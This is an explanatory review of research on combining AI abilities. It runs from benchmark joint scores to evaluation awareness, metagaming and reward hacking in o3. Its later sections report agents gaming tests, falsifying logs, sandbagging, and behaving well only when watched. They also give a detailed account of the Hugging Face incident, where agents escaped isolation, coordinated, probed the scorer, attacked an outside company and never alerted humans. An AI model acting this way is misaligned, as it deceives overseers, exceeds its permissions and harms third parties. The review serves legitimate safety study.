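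He and colleagues let their models reason freely before answering, but practice on single operations still did not prepare the models for combined tasks. In preliminary tests, requiring the models to report each intermediate state in a fixed format lowered their accuracy further. He and colleagues suggest the format may have disrupted the models' self-correction. The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and a larger model that has already practised many combinations in training may have less trouble.

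## Pairs of abilities tested in released models

With a released model, researchers can only test abilities separately and in combination and compare the scores. Zhong and colleagues did this for 17 models with CrossEval, a benchmark they built. They found a weakest-link pattern, in which the weaker ability limits the joint score. This pattern is a fair rule of thumb for predicting joint scores. It is weak evidence that abilities get worse when a model combines them, because most pairs had different prompts from the single abilities, and those prompts may have been harder.

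### How CrossEval scores a pair

CrossEval covers English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use and long context (texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens). Zhong and colleagues chose seven pairs of these abilities that often occur together in real users' requests. Each ability and each pair has 100 prompts, for a total of 1,400. Professional annotators wrote most of the prompts, but the two pairs that include Spanish use translations of English prompts.

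Many prompts have no single right answer, so GPT-4o graded the responses from 1 to 5. For each prompt, it could compare the response with three others that human experts had already rated. To check the grading, Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with the experts' ratings of the same responses and found a correlation of 0.70. The correlation was only 0.50 for English but 0.78 for image recognition with reasoning. The experts' ratings were noisy too, since two experts agreed on a response's rating only 55% of the time.

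The published scores are the 1–5 ratings rescaled to 1–100. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, scored 63.3 for reasoning, 56.8 for image recognition and 51.7 on prompts that needed both. Of the 83 joint scores, Zhong and colleagues analysed the 58 for which the two individual scores were more than three points apart. All 58 were closer to the weaker ability's score than to the stronger one's. They report that 38 fell below both individual scores and 20 fell between them, although their published scores give 37 and 21.

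The pattern varies a lot between pairs. This table, calculated from the published scores, includes all 81 joint scores for which both separate abilities also have a score:

| Pair | Models | Joint score minus weaker ability, average | Joint scores below both abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context and coding | 17 | −8.9 | 17 |
| Image recognition and reasoning | 12 | −5.0 | 10 |
| Spanish and reasoning | 17 | −1.3 | 10 |
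| Spanish and image recognition | 12 | −0.6 | 7 |
| Coding and reasoning | 17 | +0.3 | 7 |
| Tool use and reasoning | 3 | +2.7 | 0 |
| Tool use and coding | 3 | +4.1 | 0 |

Joint scores averaged 2.7 points below the score for the weaker ability. Long context with coding accounts for 70% of that shortfall, and without that pair the average shortfall is 1.0 point. Coding with reasoning had no shortfall on average, and three models scored higher on that pair than on either ability alone. The paper's count excludes those three models because their scores on the two abilities were less than three points apart.

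The choice of grader also affects the results. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the grader, 48 joint scores met the three-point condition. Of these, 24 were below the scores for both individual abilities, 18 were nearer the score for the weaker ability, and 6 were nearer the score for the stronger one.

All 17 models date from 2024, and the shortfall was smaller in the stronger ones. It averaged 7.1 points for the three Reka models, which had some of the lowest scores, and 1.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 2024 figures therefore may not apply to current models.

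### Harder prompts or a cost of combining

A joint score below the scores for both individual abilities could mean that using one ability makes a model worse at the other, or that the joint prompts were harder. Zhong and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation by giving every category the same mix of 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard prompts. But the definition of "hard" depends on the category. In English, a hard prompt contains five or more demands or requires expert knowledge. In image recognition, it may ask about five or more objects in a cluttered picture. Hard prompts for a pair may therefore differ in difficulty from hard prompts for a single ability. The labels are also only a rough guide to difficulty for models, since all four Claude models and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher on hard prompts than on medium ones.

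This probably matters most for long context with coding. Its prompts include writing code for a whole software repository, which is likely to be harder than most of the prompts for coding alone. All 17 models scored lower on this pair than on either ability alone. Zhong and colleagues regard such consistency across models as support for their conclusion, but every model answered the same 100 prompts. Unusually hard prompts would lower all the scores together, so the 17 low scores are not independent pieces of evidence.

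Many of the individual gaps could also be due to chance. The paper does not report the spread of the ratings, but if their standard deviation across prompts were one point out of five, a score based on 100 prompts would have a standard error of about 2.5 points on the 100-point scale. A three-point difference between two abilities would then be within the noise, and rerunning the test with new prompts might change which ability counts as weaker.

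The Spanish pairs allow a fairer comparison because their prompts are translations of prompts for a single ability. Translating the reasoning questions from English into Spanish lowered scores by an average of 1.6 points. Most of that drop came from the Llama and Reka models, which lost 4.0 points, while the other 11 models lost only 0.3. Translating the image recognition prompts lowered scores by 0.6 points. Across CrossEval, the average joint score was 7 points lower than the average score for a single ability, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to developers' focus on single abilities. Most of that gap disappears when the questions are the same, at least for Spanish, which adds little difficulty for most of these models.

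The translated prompts also produce a weakest-link pattern simply because a reasoning question translated into Spanish is still mainly a test of reasoning. Its score stays close to the reasoning score, which was lower than the Spanish score for 15 of the 17 models.

Even with prompts of equal difficulty, a joint score below both individual scores would not necessarily mean interference, since the product baseline is usually below both too. CrossEval's scores can't be compared with that baseline because they are average ratings. A score of about 50 could come from a model that gives perfect answers half the time and terrible ones the other half, or from one whose answers are all mediocre.

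### Matching the difficulty

A matched design would build each joint question from the same parts as the separate ones. For a chart, the model would only read the values in one prompt, do the calculation from those values supplied as text in a second, and work out the final result from the chart itself in a third. If a model gets both separate parts right for 70 of 100 charts, and combining them adds no difficulty, it should answer about 70 of the joint questions correctly. A score of 60 would suggest that combining the parts led to ten more errors. Each prompt would need several runs, since a model's answers vary.

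*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a design close to this one to test ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one test, the player opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token, which then moves to another box. A good player doesn't reopen a box already known to be empty. The models had a record of their earlier moves, so they didn't have to remember them, but they did have to work out which boxes could still hold the token. They played the game with the boxes described in text, shown in a picture, or both.

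The models generally did better with text than with pictures. In one comparison, adding text to the picture raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99 out of 1, although the text contained no new information about the game. The format made no significant difference for 11 human players, which suggests the picture version is not much harder in itself.

A model that can keep track of boxes described in text may lose track of them when it also has to read a picture. Haznitrama and colleagues found that the stronger models' mistakes with pictures were mostly failures of tracking, such as reopening an empty box, while weaker models more often chose boxes that did not exist. But a model could also reopen an empty box because it misread the picture. To separate tracking failures from misreading, the researchers would need a further condition in which the models only had to report what the picture showed.

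### Changing one ability with a prompt

Zhong and colleagues also tried to change one ability at a time and see what happened to the joint score. GPT-4o went through a model's 100 graded responses for one ability and gradually compiled up to ten principles for doing better. These principles became the model's system prompt. The experiment used Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose joint scores had been especially low. These are the changes in points for image recognition and reasoning:

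| Model | Prompt meant to improve | Reasoning | Image recognition | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Reasoning | +2.9 | −1.0 | −3.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Image recognition | −1.4 | +3.7 | +4.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Spanish | −1.6 | +2.6 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Reasoning | +3.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Image recognition | −3.3 | +6.2 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Spanish | −1.9 | +5.1 | +0.9 |

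Image recognition was the weaker ability in both models. The first two rows fit the conclusion that improving the weaker ability helps more, because Haiku's joint score rose with its image recognition and fell when only its reasoning improved. Gemini's results fit poorly, because its joint score did not improve with the prompt for image recognition. The loss in reasoning may have cancelled out the gain in image recognition, but that would mean the stronger ability mattered too.

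Across the three pairs they tested, Zhong and colleagues found ten cases in which one ability improved and the other declined. In nine, the joint score moved in the same direction as the weaker ability. However, the weaker ability was image recognition in all ten, so the result may be specific to images. Five of the ten cases paired Spanish with image recognition. The joint prompts for that pair are translated image recognition prompts, so the joint scores naturally follow the image recognition score.

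The prompt for Spanish slightly lowered both models' Spanish scores but raised their image recognition scores. Because GPT-4o derived the principles from responses to CrossEval's prompts, some of the gains may come from advice fitted to the test. Gemini's reasoning prompt, for instance, included a section on proofs that use the pigeonhole principle, a narrow topic in mathematics. A developer using the same method on new tasks might see smaller gains.

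The experiment also can't measure an interaction between the two improvements, because no model received both prompts together.

### A general factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which might suggest that their abilities support one another. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks using factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations between tests. A single factor explained 75% of the variation in scores, and each benchmark's correlation with that factor, called its loading, was above 0.76.

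A general factor describes differences between models, whereas an interaction concerns what happens when one model uses two abilities together. Suppose three models read charts correctly 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, and do calculations correctly at the same rates. Scores on the two tests are then perfectly correlated, but the joint results could be any of these:

| | Weakest model | Middle model | Strongest model |
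|---|---|---|---|
| Each ability alone | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Both, if each ability improves the other | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Both, if failures are independent | 36% | 56% | 81% |
| Both, if the abilities interfere | 10% | 35% | 65% |

A factor analysis of the separate tests uses only the first row, so it would find the same general factor in all three cases. Adding the joint test would hardly help tell them apart, because the joint score rises from the weakest model to the strongest in every case.

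Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that scores on different mental tests are positively correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews their explanations. Spearman thought that the tests draw on one mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that correlations also arise if the tests sample overlapping sets of small processes. According to a more recent theory, mutualism, abilities help one another develop. All three theories predict a general factor, but only mutualism involves abilities that strengthen each other.

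Correlations between language models' abilities also have more ordinary explanations. Larger models with more training tend to do better at everything, and so do newer ones. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although 58% of the possible scores were missing. Eight benchmarks had enough scores in common to compare, and all 28 pairs were positively correlated, with an average of 0.82. (The paper once gives the number of benchmarks as six, which would give 15 pairs.) On five benchmarks, for which 19 models had complete scores, one component explained 90% of the variation. Subtracting the general improvement over time lowered this to 77%, so part of the apparent general factor is progress between releases.

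### Whether models have become more specialised

Krakauer found that one component explained 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those from the next six months. This decline is the "fall" in his paper's title. He attributes it to companies pursuing different designs, such as reasoning models and models specialised in code. On four benchmarks, the figure fell to 64% for models released after September 2024.

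These figures come from only seven models with complete scores in each of the first two periods and four in the last, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second component statistically. By 2024, leading models were also close to the maximum score on some of these benchmarks, which could be a simpler explanation for the decline. When all the models score about the same, small random differences matter more and correlations fall, even if the relationship between the abilities has not changed.

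Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, such as gains in knowledge that reduce coding ability. After removing the general component, he found negative correlations in seven of ten pairs of benchmarks, averaging −0.24. If these correlations reflected real trade-offs, they would be evidence that developers improve some abilities in ways that weaken others.

But the calculation produces negative correlations almost automatically. When five benchmarks contribute equally to the general component, removing it amounts to subtracting each model's average score across the five (after putting them on a common scale). What is left has to add up to zero for every model, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. If the leftover scores vary by similar amounts, the correlations between them average

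−1 ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.25

The benchmarks in the analysis contribute almost equally, and the observed average of −0.24 matches the value expected from this arithmetic. The signs of the individual correlations could still be informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated, as did grade-school arithmetic and coding. However, no second component stood out from chance in Krakauer's own permutation tests.

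### Forecasting a score from other scores

A joint score on CrossEval can be predicted without knowing why it is high or low. The simplest forecast is that a model will score as well on a pair of abilities as on the weaker of the two. Across the 81 joint scores in the earlier table, this weakest-link rule is off by 4.0 points on average, compared with 5.8 for a forecast that uses the average of the two abilities. Its error varies by pair, and is 1.6 points for coding with reasoning but 8.9 for long context with coding. A developer could correct for the larger error only after measuring the joint performance of several models.

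Statistical models can combine many more scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, distinguishes two existing methods. Factor models estimate hidden abilities from benchmark scores but ignore the size of the model. Scaling-law methods take size seriously but treat every score as if it had no measurement error. His "structured capabilities model" joins them in two steps:

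abilities = effect of model size + other differences between models

benchmark scores = effect of abilities + measurement error

The effect of size is linear in the logarithm of the number of parameters. The scores are on a log-odds scale, which keeps predictions between 0% and 100%.

Kearns applied the method to 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. An ordinary factor model found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. The structured model found three sizeable factors, at 41%, 36% and 14%. He interprets the dominant factor as largely a stand-in for model size, which his method separates from ability. However, a version that used the log-odds scale but left out size found almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of scale, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to explain why there were three factors instead of one.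 The apparent structure of the abilities, like the interactions between them, depends on how the scores are expressed.

Kearns tested forecasting by hiding one task at a time and estimating each model's abilities from the other 18. He then related those abilities to the hidden task using the lowest 80% of its scores, and predicted the top 20%. Developers face a similar problem, since a new model will often be better than the ones already tested. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for a scaling-law method that also used the other scores, and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone.

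Knowing a model's other scores clearly predicts its performance better than knowing only its size. It is less certain that the structured model is better than its closest alternative. It did better on 12 of 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task about sequences of events. The predictions are also fairly rough. On the median task, the squared error was 0.53, so a model predicted to score 50% would typically score around 33% or 67%.

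Predicting a model's score on an unfamiliar task from 18 others differs from predicting how well it will combine two abilities. The method could be tested on combined abilities by hiding joint scores, such as those in CrossEval, and predicting them from the estimated abilities. If combining abilities consistently lowered scores, the predictions would be too high, and the size of the error would show how much separate tests leave out.

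### Predicting failures from internal representations

A developer with access to a model's internals may be able to find difficult combinations without first testing them. A language model represents each concept as a pattern of activity, which can be treated as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so some directions overlap. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that a model is more likely to fail when a task requires two concepts whose directions are close together. They use "interference" only for this overlap, rather than for any loss of performance.

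For two directions, the measure uses only the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 when the directions are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. To predict whether a model can give the birth year of the author of *1984*, Lu and colleagues record its activity on two simpler requests, one for the author of *1984* and one for the birth year of George Orwell. They subtract the average activity for similar prompts, so that the prompts' shared format doesn't dominate the comparison, and then calculate the cosine.

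Lu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, using only questions for which it had answered both simpler requests correctly. This removes most of the difficulty problem in CrossEval, because a wrong answer to the joint question can't be due to a missing fact. Accuracy fell as the directions became more similar. When the questions were sorted into groups by similarity, the correlation between the groups' similarity and their accuracy was −0.86. Grouping averages out much of the variation between individual questions, so the correlation overstates how well the method can predict accuracy on any one of them.

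The method also worked for facts in different languages. A model may know the capital of Spain in English and still fail to name it when asked in Japanese. Lu and colleagues compared the direction for each fact in English with a set of directions typical of the target language. In every language tested, this comparison identified failures better than ranking the questions at random. The method doesn't need the translated questions, so a company could use the ranking to decide which translations to pay for first.

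The ranking is useful for choosing which combinations to test first, but it doesn't predict how often the model will succeed at them. It also depends partly on joint results, because Lu and colleagues used a tenth of the data to choose which layer of the network to examine. They tested only one released model, and much larger models may have more capacity to represent concepts separately.

The results also do not establish that overlapping directions cause the failures. Concepts with similar directions may be related in other ways that make a question harder, and Lu and colleagues note that overlap between related concepts can sometimes help. A stronger test would push the two directions apart inside the model and check whether it then answered correctly.

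## Test recognition, reasoning and tool use in the same system

When a model fails to combine two skills, it usually gives a wrong answer, which a joint test can count. Combining abilities can also change how a model approaches a task, and it may then act in a way that nobody thought to test for. For example, a model that can recognise a test, reason about its scoring and use tools can pursue the score instead of the task.

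### From recognising a test to acting on it

Suppose a coding agent gets a task worded like a published benchmark. It infers that it is being tested, then reasons that a program will probably run a fixed set of checks on its code. If it can search and edit files, it can look for those checks and write code that passes them without solving the problem. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's time-horizon tests was similar.

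Each ability looks harmless by itself. Recognising a benchmark takes general knowledge, a good engineer thinks about how a client will check the work, and most agents need tools to do their job. Without tools, the agent in the example could only speculate about the checks. It would have little reason to look for them if it had no idea how its work would be scored, and if it took the task for a customer's request, it might not suspect that there was a score. But an agent with all three abilities may still solve the problem as instructed. To cheat, it also needs a tendency to put the score ahead of the instructions and an environment that lets it do so.

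Suppose an agent tampers with its test in 10% of runs when it has all three abilities, and never otherwise. Tests of each ability alone, or of any two together, will show no tampering. Adding up those results predicts 0%, so all 10 points are a three-way interaction on the percentage scale.

A developer can also be surprised when the abilities do not affect one another. If an agent recognises the test in 20% of runs, reasons about the scoring in half of those, and acts on its reasoning in a tenth of those, it will tamper in 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1% of runs. A developer who had measured all three rates could have predicted this if the rates stay the same when the abilities are combined. They may not, since an agent with tools might reason about the scoring more often because it can act on that reasoning.

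Of the three capabilities, recognising the test is probably the least essential to cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents a workspace with tools and checks whether they try to exploit the scoring, for instance through a metadata file or a benchmark script. Its system prompt does not mention evaluation or oversight, and agents come across the weaknesses while exploring the workspace for ordinary reasons. An agent can also cheat out of habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped, without reasoning about rewards.

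A score may not show that an agent took such a route. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) corrected the model's results on BrowseComp, a test of web research, after an improved check flagged more "unintended solutions". The check found 11 in the multi-agent version. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, the system still solved eight, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

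### Evaluation awareness during o3's training

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 occasionally wrote that a scenario looked like an alignment test, and that this reasoning affected how often the model misbehaved. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, traced the reasoning to a period of reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. During that period, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not just started to call everything an alignment test.

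Metagaming, a broader kind of reasoning, also became more common on both sorts of test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story, such as hidden tests that might run after the model submits its code. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in use, and its guesses can be wrong. Metagaming rose even in a test where total reasoning length stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

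These figures depend on another language model's reading of the reasoning traces, and *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming.

In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, recognising an alignment test did not reliably change what the model did. The model often identified the test correctly, reasoned at length, and then chose the misaligned action. In one scenario, it had to give a safety board a copy of survey answers it had submitted privately, and could falsify the copy to hide a wish for power. Its reasoning about oversight increased over training, but its rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change. One possible reason is that a model can recognise a test and still misjudge what the test rewards.

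Later training, which included alignment training, had very different effects from one test to another:

| Test | Metagaming, late in capabilities training | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late in capabilities training | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Deliberately scoring badly to avoid a penalty | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
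| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The apparent success in the last row may mean that the model learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or that it stopped writing its metagaming down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell which.

Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in another sample. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew where it was running.

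### Two copies with opposite beliefs about the grader

Because a model can act on a view of its grader without writing it down, Højmark and colleagues measured the effect on behaviour instead. They trained two copies of the same model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while another authority prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European regulation. The measure is

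grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader favours them − share when the grader favours loops

If one copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the other 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. Both copies read about both styles, which rules out the simpler explanation that reading about comprehensions just makes a model use them more.

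Across checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, the grader gap tended to grow, while gaps between the other authorities stayed near zero. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat its reward. Its grader gap was 86 points, versus 33 for the unmodified model.

The method also worked on honesty. In one coding test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. A late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether the documents said that graders reward honesty or finishing the task, while an early checkpoint's depended on this much less.

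Those four conditions form a factorial comparison, which shows an interaction between the stage of training and the belief about the grader. Like other comparisons between stages of training, it does not show which capability is responsible.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into a program through a specified vulnerability. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the open internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them shared over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

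To pass, an agent had to retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag, from its target program. By mistake, an estimated 30–40% of the targets could not be exploited in the intended way. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. Within hours, they worked out how to reconstruct the flags without breaking into anything.

However, they did not simply submit the flags, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in any other way. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the reconstructed flags would have earned a perfect score.

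The mistaken theory changed what the agents did with their tools. They tried to replace their targets with easier ones, falsify the record of their actions, and find out how the scorer worked. To learn about the scorer, they went to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs. Agents that had never read the paper might have cheated and submitted their flags without attacking anyone. This is the best evidence in the case that reasoning about the scoring had a separate effect, though nobody has rerun the agents without the paper to check.

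METR's analysis tagged the reasons given by the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
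| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents acted mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 to find solutions or records. METR therefore concluded that the main motive for the attack seemed to be understanding the scorer rather than stealing answers. But the two motives can be hard to separate, since an agent might want another run's record to learn how the scorer behaved.

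The tagging is also uncertain. METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They had no time to check the tags carefully and found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

The incident is weak evidence about whether models can detect a hidden test, because the agents' instructions described the task and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents added an elaborate and partly false theory of how the scoring worked.

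### Competing explanations

The agents may have learned this behavior in training. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the message boards back to May, when an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed and left a note asking other agents to upload it. The research model behind most of the later attack had trained while agents had unintended access to a message board and the internet. If attempts that used them earned rewards, training would have made the use of both more common. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

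METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the agreed scope of its work. It has called for inquiries into whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour in such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that o3 came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions during its training, which makes reinforcement in training a more plausible explanation. But o3 is a different model, and its observed rate of successful reward hacking in training stayed very low.

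Poor isolation explains how the agents got out. They shared a service for installing software, which let them leave one another messages and eventually reach the internet. OpenAI also missed warnings. On 27 June, responders to a security alert linked the suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Better isolation could have prevented the attack without changing the models' capabilities, but poor isolation does not explain why agents with internet access went looking for the scorer. OpenAI considers the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026).

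Coordination explains much of the attack's scale. METR believes the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents risked ruining their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it.

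Running many agents also makes rare behaviour likely to appear in at least one of them. If one agent in 10,000 would set up a message board, a test with 100 agents has a 1% chance of including such an agent, while a run with 20,000 has an 86% chance. Other agents can then pick up the discovery, even if they would never have made it themselves. However, an agent in training tried to get around its internet restrictions on 8 May, before agents began exchanging messages, so coordination does not explain how that behaviour began.

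General capability alone is harder to assess. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes the two as comparable in scale, but models of similar scale can differ in ability. The difference in shares might therefore reflect capability or something else, such as the research model's persistence, which METR describes as high. The shares also cannot be turned into rates without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

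### Removing test cues or tools

Unlike an incident, an experiment could run the same model on the same tasks with one factor removed. In a sealed environment with a decoy scorer, researchers could test the model with and without cues that the task is a test, and with and without tools that could reach the scorer, for four conditions in total.

Tampering would be a poor outcome measure for calculating the interaction because it is impossible without tools. Both conditions without tools would score zero by design, so the interaction would equal the effect of the cues on agents that have tools. Reasoning about the scorer would be a better measure because it can occur in all four conditions. If cues raised it by 5 points without tools and by 20 points with them, the interaction would be 15 points, and having tools would have changed how the model thinks about a test.

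The tools are the easier factor to remove. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a control with the same model, instructions, stopping conditions and tasks, but without access to the tool. The paper describes a series of one-factor comparisons as usually enough to find the first unsupported claim. However, changing one factor at a time cannot measure an interaction.

Removing the test cues is more difficult, because telling a model that it is not in a test is also a cue. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that produces a marker in its output in response to evaluation cues. Telling the model that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more frequent, and telling it that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the rate close to zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because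 developers can also evaluate a deployed system. Such statements may not change other models' beliefs, so Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs through training instead.

A cue can also change more than one belief. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), every trained model was more likely to call a scenario an evaluation when a cue indicated monitoring. Monitored and unmonitored runs would therefore differ in both the model's belief about oversight and its belief about being tested.

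Careful design can remove many of the hints. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) screened its prompts and tool descriptions for wording that could give information away, then searched the agents' reasoning for words about tests. It found explicit references to tests in none of 35,095 pieces of reasoning by deepseek-v4-pro and in 37 of 44,240 by mimo-v2.5. Researchers can also discard the affected runs. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) compared cues in a user's message with cues in a tool's output. Removing every transcript that mentioned a test hardly changed the difference between the two.

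Both methods miss recognition that a model does not write down, which may be most of it. When *Training Natural Schemers* asked the untrained base model directly, the model called almost every scenario an evaluation, but it had mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in only 6–23% of them. Asking the question may have prompted that answer.

Researchers can also alter the model's internal activity, as in concept-injection experiments on introspection. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that four open models mentioned being in a test more often when their activity was pushed towards the pattern associated with evaluations. The effect varied in size between models, and strong pushes could damage general performance, which would confound comparisons of reasoning or tool use.

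Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran a simpler comparison. They told every o3 checkpoint that it was being evaluated, but varied whether scoring above or below a threshold would block deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly during training only when a high score would block deployment. Since the model was told it was being tested in both versions, how much it reasoned about the test depended on the stated consequences of its score.

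### What developers test together

Some developers now look for these combinations during training as well as in finished models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that monitoring the model's internal activity revealed awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing checkpoints this way because a model that behaves well only for its grader may look the same as an aligned one in a final evaluation.

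OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face incident includes monitoring agents' reasoning, auditing alignment and regularly testing the security of its research systems. The company says its product safeguards would have flagged the attack as unsafe. But the agents in the ExploitGym runs had neither those safeguards nor the usual system prompts, because the runs were meant to measure the models' full cyber capability. Such a test needs reliable containment because it leaves out the protections that the released system would have.

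### Agents that stop or report a problem

The same abilities could also make an agent safer. An agent that recognises an impossible task, understands its instructions and has a way to contact a person could report the problem and stop.

METR found some restraint of this kind. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another continued with the attack but refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked on the message board for permission to email a dataset's owner, and an agent that considered this social engineering vetoed the request.

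But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. They often wrote that their actions were out of scope and then continued, which is monitoring without control in the terms used earlier. One acknowledged the problem but continued on the grounds that "task impossible, peers doing it". A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, while others saw no easy way to do it.

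The pass-or-fail scoring may have discouraged agents from reporting impossible tasks, just as right-or-wrong rewards discourage abstention. Developers could rerun the impossible tasks with a clear way to report them, then add credit for accurate reports. If reports became common only with the credit, the main obstacle would be the incentive rather than the agents' ability to recognise the problem.

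A model's restraint can also depend on whether it expects to be caught. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's examples, o3 obeyed an instruction not to use code after reasoning that someone might see it running the code. They point out that a model that behaves well because it believes it is monitored may misbehave in real use when it concludes, rightly or wrongly, that nobody is watching.
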